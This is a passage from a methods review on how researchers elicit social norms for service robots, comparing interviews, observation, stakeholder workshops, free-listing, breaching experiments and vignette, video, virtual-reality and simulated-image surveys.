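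In *A blessing or a burden?* (2025), researchers interviewed 15 people who worked in a church, for about an hour each, about their jobs, the purpose of the church and a social robot. They adapted the questions to each group, so managers explained how they trained staff and employees described the training they had received. Questions about training are a good way to learn about norms because newcomers have to be taught what everyone else takes for granted. But almost none of the 15 had any experience with robots, so they mostly had to imagine the one they were asked about.

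*Stakeholder perspectives on designing socially acceptable social robots and robot avatars* (2025) avoided this problem by seeking out organizations in Dubai that had already used social robots for customer service. The ten interviews, each about 50 minutes long, were with the person in each organization most directly involved in overseeing the robots. These interviewees could speak from experience but could report customers' discomfort only secondhand.

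*Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) has the most useful design for someone who wants rules. The researchers interviewed people at an elderly home for 30 to 45 minutes each and organized the questions around the robot's six tasks, such as reminding residents of therapy appointments. For each task they asked what mattered to people in current practice and what would matter with the robot. Comparing the two answers separates what people already expect of a human carer from what changes when a machine does the job. The porter question is meant to draw the same distinction on the ward.

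When people discuss robots in general, they tend to give general answers. Seven participants in *Towards Considerate Human-Robot Coexistence* (2026) insisted that a hospital should introduce robots only to improve care and workflows, so they wanted the robots to stay within clear professional boundaries. Three wanted robots to blend in. A designer can learn from these answers what people value, but not whether a robot may enter a room while a doctor is examining someone.

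### Watching for sanctions and repairs

An observer can record what people do without relying on their memory or their willingness to talk. To tell a norm from a habit, the observer looks for signs that people demand the behavior of one another, such as sanctions and repairs. A sanction is anything that marks an act as wrong, from a reprimand to a glance. A repair is what the person who committed the act does to put things right, such as apologizing or moving away. Repairs are especially good evidence because the person who broke the norm is acknowledging it.

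The observer first gets permission, then spends some time learning who is who and what counts as an ordinary day. After that, the observer takes notes, and in each note keeps what happened separate from what they think it means. These invented notes from a ward show the format.

| What happened | Sanction | Repair | Possible norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A porter speaks to a nurse who is measuring out a drug | She raises a hand without looking up | He waits, then apologizes | Do not speak to someone who is preparing medication |
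| A doctor speaks to the same nurse during the same task | None, and she answers | None | Doctors may interrupt, or she did not feel able to object |
| A visitor takes a phone call at a bedside | The patient in the next bed looks over twice | The visitor goes out to the corridor | No calls at the bedside when other patients are near |

For the second row, observers have to go back and ask the people involved, preferably the same day. The nurse may think the doctor was entitled to interrupt, or she may have resented it and kept quiet, and observers can't tell which just by watching.

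Observation can also provide a count of how often people comply, which the surveys described so far can't. The observer has to note the occasions on which nothing happened as well. Three reprimands for loud calls in a week would mean that most loud calls were reprimanded if there were four, but very few if there were sixty.

Observation can take a long time to reveal a norm that people rarely break. If people break a norm on average once every 20 hours, and the breaches are independent, an observer who watches for 40 hours has about a one in seven chance of seeing none (e⁻² ≈ 0.14). If they break it once every 100 hours, the chance is about two in three. People often break serious prohibitions least, so fieldwork is likely to miss some of the norms that are most important for a robot to follow. Interviews cover a longer period, because a nurse can remember a single serious incident from the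 past five years. Some researchers shorten the wait by breaking a norm on purpose.

### Workshops in which people write the rules

In a workshop, the organizer explains what the machine can do, asks staff and users to propose rules, and asks the others for cases in which each rule would go wrong. The group then adds an exception, rewrites the rule or drops it. If two people still disagree, the record should show both positions.

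Participants often need help to imagine a machine they have never used. In *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026), people built a storyboard about a robot that assists someone at a social meal, while a facilitator asked them why they chose their scenes. The facilitator left questions about the robot's appearance and further roles until the end, because participants might not have been able to picture these at first.

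Townsend and colleagues set out a more formal procedure for eliciting SLEEC rules, using the example of a robot that helps people get dressed at home. Participating stakeholders can include users, carers, health practitioners, advocacy groups, developers, lawyers, ethicists and members of the public.

Townsend and colleagues' procedure starts with the seven basic duties listed by the philosopher W. D. Ross, which include justice and not harming others, and adds principles from law, professional codes, religious doctrine and other sources. For the dressing robot, the stakeholders work with autonomy, privacy and the avoidance of harm. A robot cannot act directly on a principle such as autonomy, so they look for a more concrete proxy for each one. Obtaining consent and following instructions are proxies for autonomy, and one proxy for privacy is keeping other people from seeing the user undressed.

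Roboticists then list the machine's abilities, and the group connects the two lists by asking what each principle is meant to protect in this case and how the robot could put it into practice. Voice recognition, for example, lets the robot receive consent. The group draws preliminary rules from these connections and checks each one for conflicts with other principles.

The curtain rule, with its two exceptions, came about in this way. Townsend and colleagues record which principles gain and lose at each step.

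| Step | Text of the rule | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary rule | When the user tells the robot to open the curtains, it opens them | Autonomy | Privacy, if the user is undressed |
| First exception | Unless the user is undressed, in which case it refuses and explains why | Privacy, explainability | Autonomy, psychological health |
| Second exception | Unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them | Autonomy, psychological health | Privacy |

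The group finds the second exception only because it has to examine the first as if it were a new rule. Refusing to open the curtains protects the user from being seen, but it may upset them by taking away control over their own window. The group judges that serious distress is worse than the loss of privacy. Townsend and colleagues mention a further possible exception for night-time, when the robot could open the curtains if the lights were off.

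The result still looks incomplete. A human carer faced with an undressed and distressed person would probably fetch a blanket and then open the curtains, but the rule only lets the robot open them or refuse. Watching carers for an afternoon might have revealed that third option. Another rule tells the robot to close the curtains while dressing the user, unless they are on the third floor or above, an exception that someone living opposite a taller building would want to change.

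Townsend and colleagues accept that nobody can list every exception. They advise stopping when it is reasonably obvious that no relevant ones remain, or when more work would add no confidence. These criteria leave a lot to judgment. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, which extends the procedure, says that researchers still need to develop formal stopping criteria.

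A group can miss errors in a rule, as an example in the newer paper shows. Its home-care robot calls emergency support within four minutes of detecting a person on the floor, unless the person does not assent. Taken literally, this rule leaves unconscious people without help, because they can't assent. A software check finds the error, and the revised exception applies only to responsive people. The robot therefore needs a way to check responsiveness, such as asking "Are you okay?" and detecting a reply.

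The revision also limits the ban on calling to one minute, so that it doesn't block a call about a fire. After that minute, the rule no longer stops the robot from calling for help when a conscious person has refused it. This changes the norm to solve a timing problem, and the person who fell might well object. The paper does require engineers to resolve such problems with the stakeholders.

### The costs, and what defenders reply

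These methods usually cover few sites and few people. The church study had five groups, but only two of the 15 participants were paid frontline workers. If all 15 had agreed on a rule and were a random sample from a large workforce, the 95% interval for the share of workers who agree would still start at about 78%. For the two frontline workers alone, it would start at about 16%. Surveys also take much less time per answer. The church interviews took about 15 hours before analysis, more than twice as long as Apthorpe and colleagues' whole smart-home survey.

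Ethnographers reply that they want to know which norms exist, how people enforce them and why, rather than to estimate a share, and that one well-understood case can establish that a norm exists. The calculation also assumes a large workforce. In a church with 40 workers, a sample of 15 covers more than a third of the community, and few national surveys cover so large a share of their population. The reply is sound for a designer building a robot for that church, but much weaker for someone who wants rules for churches in general.

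People may also behave differently when they are observed. Staff may be gentler with patients, for example, or stricter about hand-washing. Fieldworkers answer that people find it hard to keep up a performance for weeks, particularly when they are busy, and that survey respondents can also make their answers look better. Long stays help, though people could hide a dislike of the observer for the whole study. Observers can also introduce bias by choosing what to write down. Two observers who take notes separately can at least find out how often they disagree.

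Workshops give confident and senior participants more influence. *Towards Considerate Embodied AI* (2026) reports a series of workshops to design robots for an emergency department, a sleep clinic and a residential care facility. Of the 22 participants who gave their details, nine were programmers and six were makers. The sleep clinic had two representatives, its Chief of Sleep Medicine and a medical student, who would probably find it hard to contradict the chief about how people behave in the clinic. The participants were unpaid, and the organizers asked the health workers to commit to the whole series, which probably excluded the busiest ones.

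Organizers usually hold separate workshops for different groups so that people can speak more freely. At the elderly home, the researchers held one 90-minute workshop for five care staff, three therapists and a bystander, and another for three residents. A member of the care staff accompanied the residents, perhaps for practical reasons, but residents may hesitate to criticize their care in front of someone who provides it. Organizers can also have participants write down their rules before anyone speaks.

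Townsend and colleagues don't expect discussion to settle every conflict, and warn that it can reveal deeper ones. They think a group has still made progress if it knows exactly where its members disagree and has a policy for such cases. The newer paper even counts it as a positive outcome when developers cancel a project because stakeholders can't agree. In *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, Townsend, Parnell and Getir Yaman (2025) look instead to interaction between the person and the machine to resolve such conflicts. None of this helps a group in which the student never voiced an objection, because its record will show agreement.

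Results from different sites are hard to compare. The church researchers asked managers and employees different questions, so differences in their answers may come from the questions. Defenders of these methods reply, reasonably, that a standard question can be equally misleading if it means something different in each place. The elderly home study suggests that researchers can standardize the topics and still let people answer in their own words. Its interviewers asked open questions about the same six tasks, first without the robot and then with it, and another home could use the same twelve topics.

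## Norms that people leave out when they list them

Ethnographers and survey researchers agree that people know more norms than they list. They disagree about how many norms people leave out and whether a better survey could elicit them. The omitted norms include tacit ones, which people follow and recognize but do not mention when a researcher asks for the rules.

People leave norms out for at least three reasons. A library visitor may forget a rule, such as returning borrowed headphones to the desk. She may think a rule too obvious to mention, such as not tearing pages out of the books. Or she may never have put a rule into words, such as how close she can sit to a stranger when other tables are free.

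Why people leave out a norm affects whether a larger sample would help. People forget different norms, so another respondent will probably list what one forgot. But if everyone thinks a norm is too obvious to mention, adding respondents won't help.

### How much people forget

Psychologists distinguish whether a person has an item in memory (availability) from whether they can retrieve it at a given moment (accessibility). Unsworth, Spillers and Brewer (2012) trace this distinction to Tulving and Pearlstone's 1966 work. A norm must be both available and accessible to appear in a free-list, but people can often recognize a norm they failed to retrieve.

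The best measurements of forgetting come from lists of people, because researchers can check them against a register of names but have no register of norms. Devon Brewer (2000) reviewed this research in *Forgetting in the recall-based elicitation of personal and social networks*. In eight churches, clubs and workplaces in Illinois, members recalled between 16% and 90% as many acquaintances as they recognized when an interviewer later read out the names. Residents of an Australian dormitory forgot an average of 20% of their friends there. Of those with a close or best friend in the building, 26% left out at least one such friend, so importance doesn't guarantee recall.

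Interviewers can recover some of what people forget, and Brewer's review gives the size of the gains.

| What the interviewer did | Respondents | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Asked who else there was | 11 staff of a university department | 4% more names |
| Asked the same in a second interview | 7 of the staff | 16% more names |
| Asked repeatedly who else there was | People listing sexual or drug-injection partners | About 5% of all partners recalled |
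| Read the list back, then asked again | The same people | About another 5% |
| Repeated several of the original questions later on | 86 adults in the Oakland area | 34% more names |

Individuals varied a lot around these averages. In the first row, at least half of the staff added nobody, while one person in the second interview added 70%. Persistent questioning can elicit much more. Four women who tried to remember their high school classmates said after a few minutes that they could recall no more, but the interviewer kept them trying for four to ten hours in all. In the first session they named only about 40% to 53% of the classmates they eventually recalled.

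*Supplementary Interviewing Techniques to Maximize Output in Free Listing Tasks* (Brewer, 2002) covers free-listing in general. Brewer reports that nonspecific prompting, reading the list back, and using each listed item as a cue for similar ones substantially increase the number of items, both per person and for the group. These techniques require no prior knowledge of the topic, which suits a researcher who is new to a setting. Brewer adds that some people stop early because they don't realize that the interviewer wants a complete list.

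The length of a list doesn't show how complete it is. In the dormitory, people who recalled more friends also forgot more (r = 0.44), and Brewer found no reliable predictor of the proportion a person will forget. False names were rare, however. If the same holds for norms, a rule that only one person lists is more likely to be genuine than invented, and the researcher should keep it for checking.

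Forgetting probably does less damage to a norm survey than to a survey of friends, because other members of the community can list a norm that one respondent forgets, but only she can name her own friends. Even if only one person in twenty thinks of a rule while listing, a sample of 100 will almost certainly include someone who lists it.

### Recognizing what other people listed

Malle and colleagues followed their listing study with a recognition test. They recruited 360 people online, assigned each to one kind of norm, and showed each person four of the eight pictured scenes. Below each picture, 14 actions appeared one at a time with a question such as "Are you supposed to do this here?", and the respondent pressed a key for yes or no. Seven of the actions were local, meaning that people in the listing study had often given them for that scene. The other seven were nonlocal, meaning that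 they were common answers for other scenes.

| Kind of norm | Yes to local actions | Yes to nonlocal actions | Yes to local actions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 95% | 51% | 90% |
| Permissions | 98% | 65% | 94% |
| Prohibitions | 83% | 68% | 47% |

The last column is calculated from the first two, on the assumption that people who don't know a norm say yes to it as often as people did to nonlocal actions. For prescriptions, this gives (0.95 − 0.51)/(1 − 0.51) = 0.90 as the share who know the norm. This correction is probably too large, because some of the nonlocal actions were probably norms in the new scene too.

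The gap between recall and recognition is large. In the listing study, between 30% and 75% of respondents listed each of the top five prescriptions and permissions. If 90% know a prescription and 30% list it, two thirds of those who know it have left it out. People list these norms most readily, so the gap may be wider for less prominent ones.

Some of the high rates come from how Malle and colleagues cleaned their data. They removed 17 of the last 339 respondents for saying yes to five or fewer of the 28 local actions, since such people had probably misunderstood the task or were not cooperating. This was reasonable, but keeping them would have lowered the overall rate for local actions by about four points.

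The yes answers to nonlocal actions are harder to interpret. Malle and colleagues conclude that norms are less specific to their settings than the lists suggested, and that a norm from one scene may still hold, more weakly, in another. But respondents may say yes too readily, because a yes takes no effort and the format doesn't let them answer "it's fine, but nobody expects it." Malle and colleagues also left out nonlocal actions that would have been absurd in the new scene, such as checking out books in a public restroom. The 51% therefore describes actions that could plausibly fit, and a random set of actions would presumably get fewer yeses.

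A researcher can make a yes answer more informative by offering a third answer, such as "nobody minds either way", and by asking how strongly people would object to a breach. Including a few decoys that are certainly not norms of the setting also helps, because the rate of yes answers to them shows how often respondents say yes whether or not a norm exists.

Respondents did worst on prohibitions. Their average d′, a measure of how well people tell two sets of items apart, with 0 meaning not at all, was 1.44 for prescriptions and 0.50 for prohibitions. Malle and colleagues infer that people have real difficulty telling which prohibitions belong to a scene, and reject the simpler explanation that prohibitions apply in more places. Their analysis can't settle which explanation is right, because it counts every yes to a nonlocal action as a mistake. If littering is forbidden in both a cave and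 a boardroom, a respondent who correctly says so in both will get a low score.

### Acts that nobody considers

Malle and colleagues explained the results of the listing study by proposing that people think of a prohibition only when they consider breaking it. Recalling every prohibition when entering a setting would waste effort on acts the person was never going to perform, such as murder on a beach. Respondents' reaction times fit this explanation, since they accepted local prescriptions faster than nonlocal ones but did not do so for prohibitions. The results favor this explanation over another that the researchers had considered, that prohibitions would come to mind more easily than prescriptions because people generally give more weight to bad things than to good ones.

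On this account, some of the prohibitions that a survey misses are ones that a robot would need, though a person would not. People don't list rules against acts they don't consider, but a machine that searches for the quickest way to reach a goal may consider those acts. For example, a library robot that has to put every book back on the shelves by closing time could save time by taking a book out of a reader's hands. Visitors probably wouldn't have listed a rule against this, because none of them has been tempted to do it.

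A recognition test can help here if the candidate actions come from the robot's planning software. The designer runs the software in a simulated library, collects the actions it proposes, and asks people whether each is forbidden. This resembles the last stage of Malle and colleagues' method for teaching robots norms, in which people correct the robot's proposals. People's readiness to say yes is still a problem. Respondents said that 68% of nonlocal prohibitions applied, and a robot that treated all such answers as correct might do very little. The designer could ask one group whether an act is forbidden and another whether it is allowed, and look closely at any act for which most people in both groups say yes.

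Malle and colleagues tested only eight ordinary scenes, and they note that dangerous places may bring more prohibitions to mind. For example, someone asked to list the norms of a chemistry laboratory might begin with what not to touch.

### Making the unspoken visible by breaking it

The sociologist Harold Garfinkel was interested in expectations so familiar that people see them without noticing them. An example in his *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967) shows how much people leave unsaid. A student reported telling his wife that their four-year-old had put a penny in a parking meter without being lifted up. She asked whether he had taken the boy to the record store. Her question makes sense only because both knew that using a parking meter meant the father had stopped somewhere, and which shops he had planned to visit. People omit what they assume the listener knows, and respondents may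 do the same with a researcher. Asking respondents what they would tell a child, or a visitor from a country without libraries, may bring out some of the obvious rules.

Garfinkel had students break unstated expectations to expose them, a method now called a breaching experiment. In one exercise, students held an ordinary conversation with a friend or acquaintance and insisted that the other person explain commonplace remarks. Twenty-three students reported 25 such encounters. When a woman mentioned a flat tire and the student asked what she meant, she was stunned and then hostile. A man asked "How are you?" and, when the student asked in what regard, went red and said that he didn't give a damn. Others asked whether the student was sick.

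These reactions are sanctions, so they indicate a norm, roughly "do not ask people to define plain remarks." Probably no one would include that norm in a free-list.

In another of Garfinkel's exercises, described in Quality Research International's *Researching the Real World*, students behaved like boarders in their own homes for 15 to 60 minutes. They were polite, used formal address and spoke only when spoken to. Some families reacted with astonishment, bewilderment or shock, and nine of the 49 students could not carry out the exercise. Most people would list politeness as a norm for guests, but the exercise shows that the same conduct can break a norm when it comes from a son or daughter.

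### Asking for a seat on the subway

The psychologist Stanley Milgram tested the unwritten rule that subway seats go to whoever gets there first, and later wrote up the study with his student John Sabini. Luo's newspaper article *Excuse Me. May I Have Your Seat?* (2004) describes how ten students asked seated riders on the New York subway for their seats in the spring of 1972. Each made 14 requests while a partner observed, and they used four versions of the request.

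| Version of the request | Riders who gave up the seat or moved over |
|---|---|
| "Excuse me. May I have your seat?" | 68% |
| The student first asked the partner, loudly, whether it would be all right to ask someone for a seat | 42% |
| The student said that it was hard to read a book standing up | 38% |
| The student handed over a written note | About 50% |

Forty-one riders received the plain request, so the 95% interval around 68% runs from about 54% to 82%. If the students completed all 140 requests, about 100 were left for the other three versions, too few to rank them. The drop from 68% to 38% is probably real. One likely reason is that riders who heard no explanation assumed the need was serious, while wanting to read a paperback gave them grounds to refuse.

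The stronger evidence of a norm came from the people who broke it. Milgram's first class recoiled from the idea of asking riders for their seats, and the one volunteer came back with 14 trials instead of the 20 he had promised. When Milgram tried it himself, he could not get the words out at first. When he finally got a seat, he felt a need to look ill enough to deserve it. One student feared she would throw up. Two reporters who repeated the exercise for Luo's article struggled with similar inhibitions, although 13 of the 15 riders they asked gave up their seats.

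This distress makes the 68% harder to interpret, because some riders may have given up their seats because the person asking looked ill. The student who felt sick wondered whether riders had simply thought she needed the seat. When another of Milgram's associates tried it, he turned so pale that the rider jumped up and put him in the seat.

The norm could be put into words. One former student recalled her reaction to the assignment: "As a Bronxite, I knew, you don't do this." She could state the prohibition as soon as somebody proposed the act, much as Malle and colleagues' account predicts. A recognition question would probably have uncovered the norm with far less stress for everyone.

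### What breaching can miss

Breaching works only on a norm the researcher already suspects. Garfinkel could have his students ask people to explain themselves because he had already worked out that people don't normally do this. He also published only excerpts that he selected from the students' reports, with no comparison group of ordinary conversations.

Livingston (2017), writing about breaching as a class assignment, says that students' reports can also be unreliable because some students lose their nerve and make them up. He adds that bystanders react in a few predictable ways. They ignore the breach, look puzzled, or guess that it's a stunt. A puzzled look shows that something was odd but not which rule the bystander had in mind, and people who suspect a stunt are no longer reacting to a breach.

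Sometimes nobody reacts when someone breaks a norm. The Psychologist reports on research by Berger and Hevenstone, who staged littering in Bern and New York. Nearly half of the acts in Switzerland drew a response, usually a mild one such as head-shaking or picking up the litter. In New York, a third did, and someone intervened directly in only 4% of cases. With a one-in-three chance of a reaction each time, a researcher who broke a norm five times would see no reaction about 13% of the time, (2/3)⁵, and might conclude that the norm didn't exist.

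Breaking a norm to study it also has ethical limits. One of Milgram's students felt he was deceiving subway riders, so he gave them a card afterward to explain the experiment. On a hospital ward, explaining the experiment afterward would not excuse interrupting a nurse who is measuring out a drug.

### How each camp would fill the gap

Researchers who favor free-listing answer that the omissions are a reason to list more carefully. Besides prompting, they can use successive free-listing, which respondents readily understand, according to *Successive Free Listing* (2000). They can also follow *Free List Interviewing* and use the lists as the content of later survey questions. In a library, for example, 30 people might list the norms, and another 100 could then judge every item, mixed with decoys. This design deals well with forgetting, but it can't recover a norm that none of the 30 mentions.

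Those who prefer rating surveys would use a behavior–situation matrix, in which respondents rate how appropriate each act is in each situation. The matrix can include acts that respondents might think too obvious to list, such as fighting. A rating is also more informative than a yes, because a respondent can mark an act as only just appropriate. But the matrix contains only acts that the researcher has put into words, so a norm that nobody has ever stated can be included only after someone notices it.

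Observers claim to be especially good at noticing norms that people leave out when they list them. According to CBS New York's *Hunter College Students Conduct Study To See If Chivalry Is Dead*, students at Hunter College watched 5,000 New York subway riders for a month and found that as cars filled up, the share of men who were sitting fell far below the share of women who were. A passenger interviewed for the report said that he would certainly stand for an elderly or disabled person, but for a woman "not all the time". His answer only partly describes the pattern the students found, though men may also stand for reasons unrelated to any norm.

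Observation can also miss a norm that people would state at once. *Seeing a Superhero on the Subway Makes People More Likely to Surrender*, in Nautilus, describes an experiment in which a woman wearing a false belly to look pregnant boarded packed subway cars in Milan. On ordinary trips, 38% of passengers offered her a seat, but when a man dressed as Batman got on by another door, more than 67% did. The extra offers suggest that many passengers had a norm of giving pregnant women a seat but weren't attending to it on the ordinary trips, so an observer who saw only those trips might have concluded that Milan had no such norm.

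Garfinkel denies that common understandings consist of agreement on a set of topics, however long, or that people consult them like entries stored in advance. In a conversation, people work out what a remark means from who is speaking, what came before and what comes next, so the understanding is something they do. If he is right, even a complete list of norms would not amount to knowing how to behave.

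His examples support part of this. The norm against asking people to define plain remarks can be written down, as it is above, so at least some unspoken expectations can be listed once somebody notices them. But a household robot with this rule in its memory would still have to judge how many questions are too many. When one student questioned his fiancée about the words she used, she answered for the first minute and a half as if the questions were legitimate, and only then became nervous and told him to stop.

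## Showing the setting by name, image, video or simulation

Garfinkel observed that people work out what a remark means from its circumstances, and the same is true of survey questions. People answering a question about a library are usually somewhere else, so they have to imagine the library unless the researcher shows it to them. Researchers can name or describe the setting, or show it in a photograph, film or simulation. Supporters of pictures and simulations argue that respondents give more realistic and more comparable answers when they all see the same place. But a picture also includes details the researcher didn't mean to ask about.

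### What each format fixes

| Format | The same for every respondent | Left to each respondent |
|---|---|---|
| Name ("a library") | The kind of place | Which library, how busy it is, who is there |
| Written description | The details in the text | Everything else, such as faces, light and noise |
| Photograph | The look of one library at one moment | Sounds, and what happened before and after |
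| Film | What other people there do and say | How those people would react to the respondent |
| Simulation | The space around the respondent and the distance to other people | What would follow later from their behavior |

Respondents who read only "a library" probably think of a typical one. This suits a designer who wants rules for libraries in general, but not a designer whose robot will work in a single building. A photograph doesn't show what role the respondent should imagine having, so Malle and colleagues added a sentence about that role to their pictured scenes.

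Written descriptions leave out more detail than they seem to. In *The Virtual Reality Scenario Method*, Van Gelder, de Vries and colleagues (2019) give the example of a bar described as crowded and noisy, with sports on the television screens. Readers still have to imagine the lighting, the music, the other customers and their expressions. In ISPR's *Virtual bar scenes are a new tool* (2024), the criminologist Jessica Deitzer says that such gaps introduce variation between respondents.

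In *Fear of the Dark?*, Eifler and Petzold (2022) base a similar argument on dual coding theory, which holds that memory has one system for language and another for images. People process a picture with both systems at once, but they process a text with the verbal system first and only then form an image. Readers' images should therefore vary more from person to person than viewers' images do.

### Text, tables, photographs and film

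The smallest change of format is to present the same details as a table instead of a short story. Shamon, Dülmer and Giza (2022), in *The Factorial Survey*, compared the two in an online experiment with a quota sample, in which researchers recruit set numbers of people from different groups. Tables produced less nonresponse, especially among less educated people. They didn't save time, and answers to them were no less consistent. Auspurg and Hinz had earlier found no difference between the formats among students, which fits with tables helping less educated people most.

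*The Impact of Presentation Format on Conjoint Designs* repeated the comparison with partly different results. Nonresponse was the same in both formats, but people who saw tables gave more consistent ratings and ignored fewer details. They also liked the questionnaire better but were less likely to take part in later rounds. Tables probably have some advantage, though the two studies differ on what it is. Greater consistency doesn't make the answers more realistic, since people in a waiting room don't see its features in a list.

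Eifler and Petzold compared written vignettes with photographs. They invited all roughly 20,000 students at a German university to an online survey and randomly assigned those who took part to one format. Each participant saw eight of 48 urban scenes and said how safe they would feel in each one. The scenes varied in details such as litter, lighting, passers-by and unsupervised young people.

Every detail changed the ratings in the same direction, whether people saw photographs or read written vignettes. The effects differed in strength only for physical features such as darkness, where they were slightly stronger with photographs. Written vignettes seemed to produce slightly less measurement error. Eifler, Petzold and Verbeek-Teres (2023), in *Presentation Format Differences in Factorial Surveys*, found no relevant difference between the formats in the overall ratings from the same experiment.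 Students who saw photographs finished about 54 seconds sooner and were about 18 percentage points less likely to call the survey tiring, but they were not significantly less likely to drop out.

Photographs therefore save effort without changing the answers much, at least for details that a camera can capture. In the clinic survey, a photograph could show how many people are waiting and whether the caller wears a uniform, but not the two details with the largest weights, which were how loudly she talks and why she is calling.

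Eifler and Petzold also describe two older comparisons that included film. In one, from 2003, Rashotte found that readers and viewers used different information to form impressions of a social event. Viewers picked up nonverbal behavior more easily, but both groups relied on the same information to judge the people in it.

Eifler's 2007 study compared people's answers with observed behavior. Written vignettes overestimated how often people cross against a red light and underestimated how often they cycle through one. Both written and visual vignettes overestimated how often people ignore a lost letter, but the visual ones did so by less. Because the errors from written vignettes ran in both directions, a researcher can't correct for them by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

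### A bar fight in text and in virtual reality

Van Gelder and colleagues ran their experiment at a Dutch music festival in 2015. They alternately assigned men to read a story or experience it through virtual-reality goggles. In the story, the participant finds a stranger asking his girlfriend for her phone number, and an argument follows. The virtual version was a 360-degree film of actors in an Amsterdam pub. Viewers could look around but not influence events. The researchers analyzed answers from 145 of the 153 men who signed up.

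| Average rating | Read the story | Saw it in virtual reality |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling of being present | 2.92 | 3.16 |
| Realism | 3.33 | 3.50 |
| Intention to use violence | 2.18 | 2.42 |
| Attractiveness of Lisa | 5.26 | 3.92 |

The first three differences are small, at 0.40, 0.28 and 0.18 standard deviations. The difference in intended violence is significant only after an adjustment for how attractive the men found Lisa. Without the adjustment, the correlation between format and intention is 0.09. The format changed how the men rated Lisa, so it is debatable whether the analysis should adjust for those ratings.

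The two groups did not differ significantly in anger, in the risk they saw in fighting, or in the shame and guilt they expected to feel afterward. Of these measures, shame and guilt are the closest to a norm against violence. But with only 145 men, the study could easily have missed a difference of a third of a standard deviation.

The effect on the ratings of Lisa was by far the largest. Van Gelder and colleagues suggest that readers pictured their own partner or an imaginary one, while viewers had to accept a stranger in that role. This is good evidence that respondents fill in missing details, and that the details they add can shift the average answer.

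Readers' ratings varied about as much as viewers', although Deitzer's remark and dual coding theory would suggest that readers disagree more. The standard deviation of the ratings of Lisa was 1.35 among readers, who each had to imagine her, and 1.42 among viewers, who all saw the same actress. The spread of intended violence was also no wider among readers (1.28 against 1.40). Showing everyone a photograph of the same library may therefore not make their judgments of it more alike.

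Van Gelder and colleagues point out that simulations in which people can move can measure the distance a person keeps from others. The other formats don't offer this. With such a simulation, a respondent could show how close to a stranger she would sit without having to put the norm into words.

Researchers could also use a simulation to breach norms that they can't ethically breach in a real ward, such as not interrupting a nurse who is measuring out a drug. Van Gelder and colleagues cite a virtual version of Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a simulated learner. Participants knew that the learner and the shocks weren't real, but they tended to react as if they were, even in their heart rate.

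### A robot in the room and on film

Researchers can also compare a film with the event itself. In *Comparing Human Robot Interaction Scenarios Using Live and Video Based Methods*, Woods, Walters and colleagues had a robot bring a television remote control to 15 people seated in a mock living room, approaching from the front, the left or the right. The same people also watched films of these approaches with an actor in the chair, and half of them saw the films first.

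The last column of the table shows how much agreement to expect if a person's answers to the film and to the live robot were unrelated.

| Question | Same answer live and on film | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Most preferred direction | 8 of 14 people (57%) | 44% |
| Least preferred direction | 11 of 13 people (85%) | 74% |
| Speed of the robot | 13 of 15 people (87%) | 47% |

Only the agreement about speed is far above the expected level. The 85% looks high mainly because most people gave the same answer in both formats. Agreement about whether the robot stopped too close or too far away ranged from 60% to 80%, depending on the direction.

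The films did reproduce the main finding about the group, which was that most people liked it least when the robot came from the front. Woods and colleagues had expected people to prefer this approach, where they could see the robot the whole time. Film may therefore be adequate for learning a group's preferences, even if it is a weak guide to each person's.

Woods, Dautenhahn and colleagues, in *Methodological Issues in HRI*, repeated the comparison with 42 people in an apartment and again found high agreement. People strongly disliked a robot approaching from the front when they were sitting or had their back to a wall, and accepted it more readily when they stood in an open space. Both methods revealed this difference, which a robot's rules need to take into account.

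Woods and colleagues expect film to work less well when the person and the robot interact more, because a film can't respond. They cite research in which babies happily interacted with their mothers over live video but became distressed when they watched a recording. To elicit a norm such as waiting for one's turn to speak, respondents may need to take part in the exchange.

These experiments measured feelings of safety, intentions, impressions, and comfort with a robot, not the norms of a setting. *Effect of scenario media on human-robot interaction evaluation* (Xu, Ng and colleagues, 2012) compared text, video and live interaction, but it also studied how people evaluate robots. So it is uncertain whether people would list or rate different norms for a library depending on whether they saw its name, a photograph or a film of it.

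A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could randomly assign 600 people to the three formats and have them rate the same 15 acts. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5, the margin of error for the difference between two formats would be about 0.3 for each act.

### Robot actions in a simulated living room

To build the MANNERS-DB dataset, Tjomsland, Kalkan and Gunes (2020, *Mind Your Manners!*) used a game engine to generate 1,000 still images of a living room with a robot in it. For each image, 15 people on a crowdsourcing site rated how appropriate it would be for the robot to do certain actions, from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), and explained their ratings in their own words. The 16 actions included vacuuming, carrying drinks and starting a conversation. To catch careless respondents, the researchers also asked whether the picture contained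 a child or an animal.

The design resembles a factorial vignette survey with pictures instead of text. The computer randomly chose the details of each image, including the number of people, children and animals, their positions, whether they were facing the robot, how far away they were, and whether music was playing. Participants rated vacuuming and carrying large objects as less appropriate when the robot was close to others, and starting a conversation as more appropriate when it was near people and facing them.

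Respondents could judge distance from these pictures much more easily than from a phrase such as "nearby". But every picture shows the same living room, and the varied features don't include the time of day, the occasion, whose home it is, or how the people are related. A funeral gathering and a birthday party with the same arrangement of guests would therefore be shown as the same scene. The images are also still, so a respondent can't tell whether someone is about to stand up.

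Tjomsland and colleagues report high reliability, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.885 for actions within a circle around the robot and 0.851 for actions along an arrow. Alpha measures internal consistency. If they calculated it across the actions, the high values mean that ratings of one action tend to rise and fall with ratings of the others, which doesn't show that people agree about a scene.

Later datasets add different rooms and robots. According to *GRACE* (2024), a paper on generating socially appropriate robot actions, MannersDB+ has 1,000 home scenes for each of three robots, with ratings from 9,238 people. *Mind the Context* (Karpinski, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) combines it with OfficeDB, which has 600 scenes for each of five office spaces, including a hallway and a meeting room. The paper's motivating example is a robot cleaning while people are in the room, which may be fine in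 a living room but disruptive in a meeting.

Each picture in the combined data has only about three ratings. If ratings of a picture have a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error for their average is about 1.1 with three ratings, compared with 0.5 with the 15 ratings in the original. Averages for a whole room are much more precise because they pool hundreds of pictures. Karpinski and colleagues use the data to train a model and don't report how the ratings of each action differ between rooms, although the data would allow the comparison.

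### Incidental details, single pictures and staged scenes

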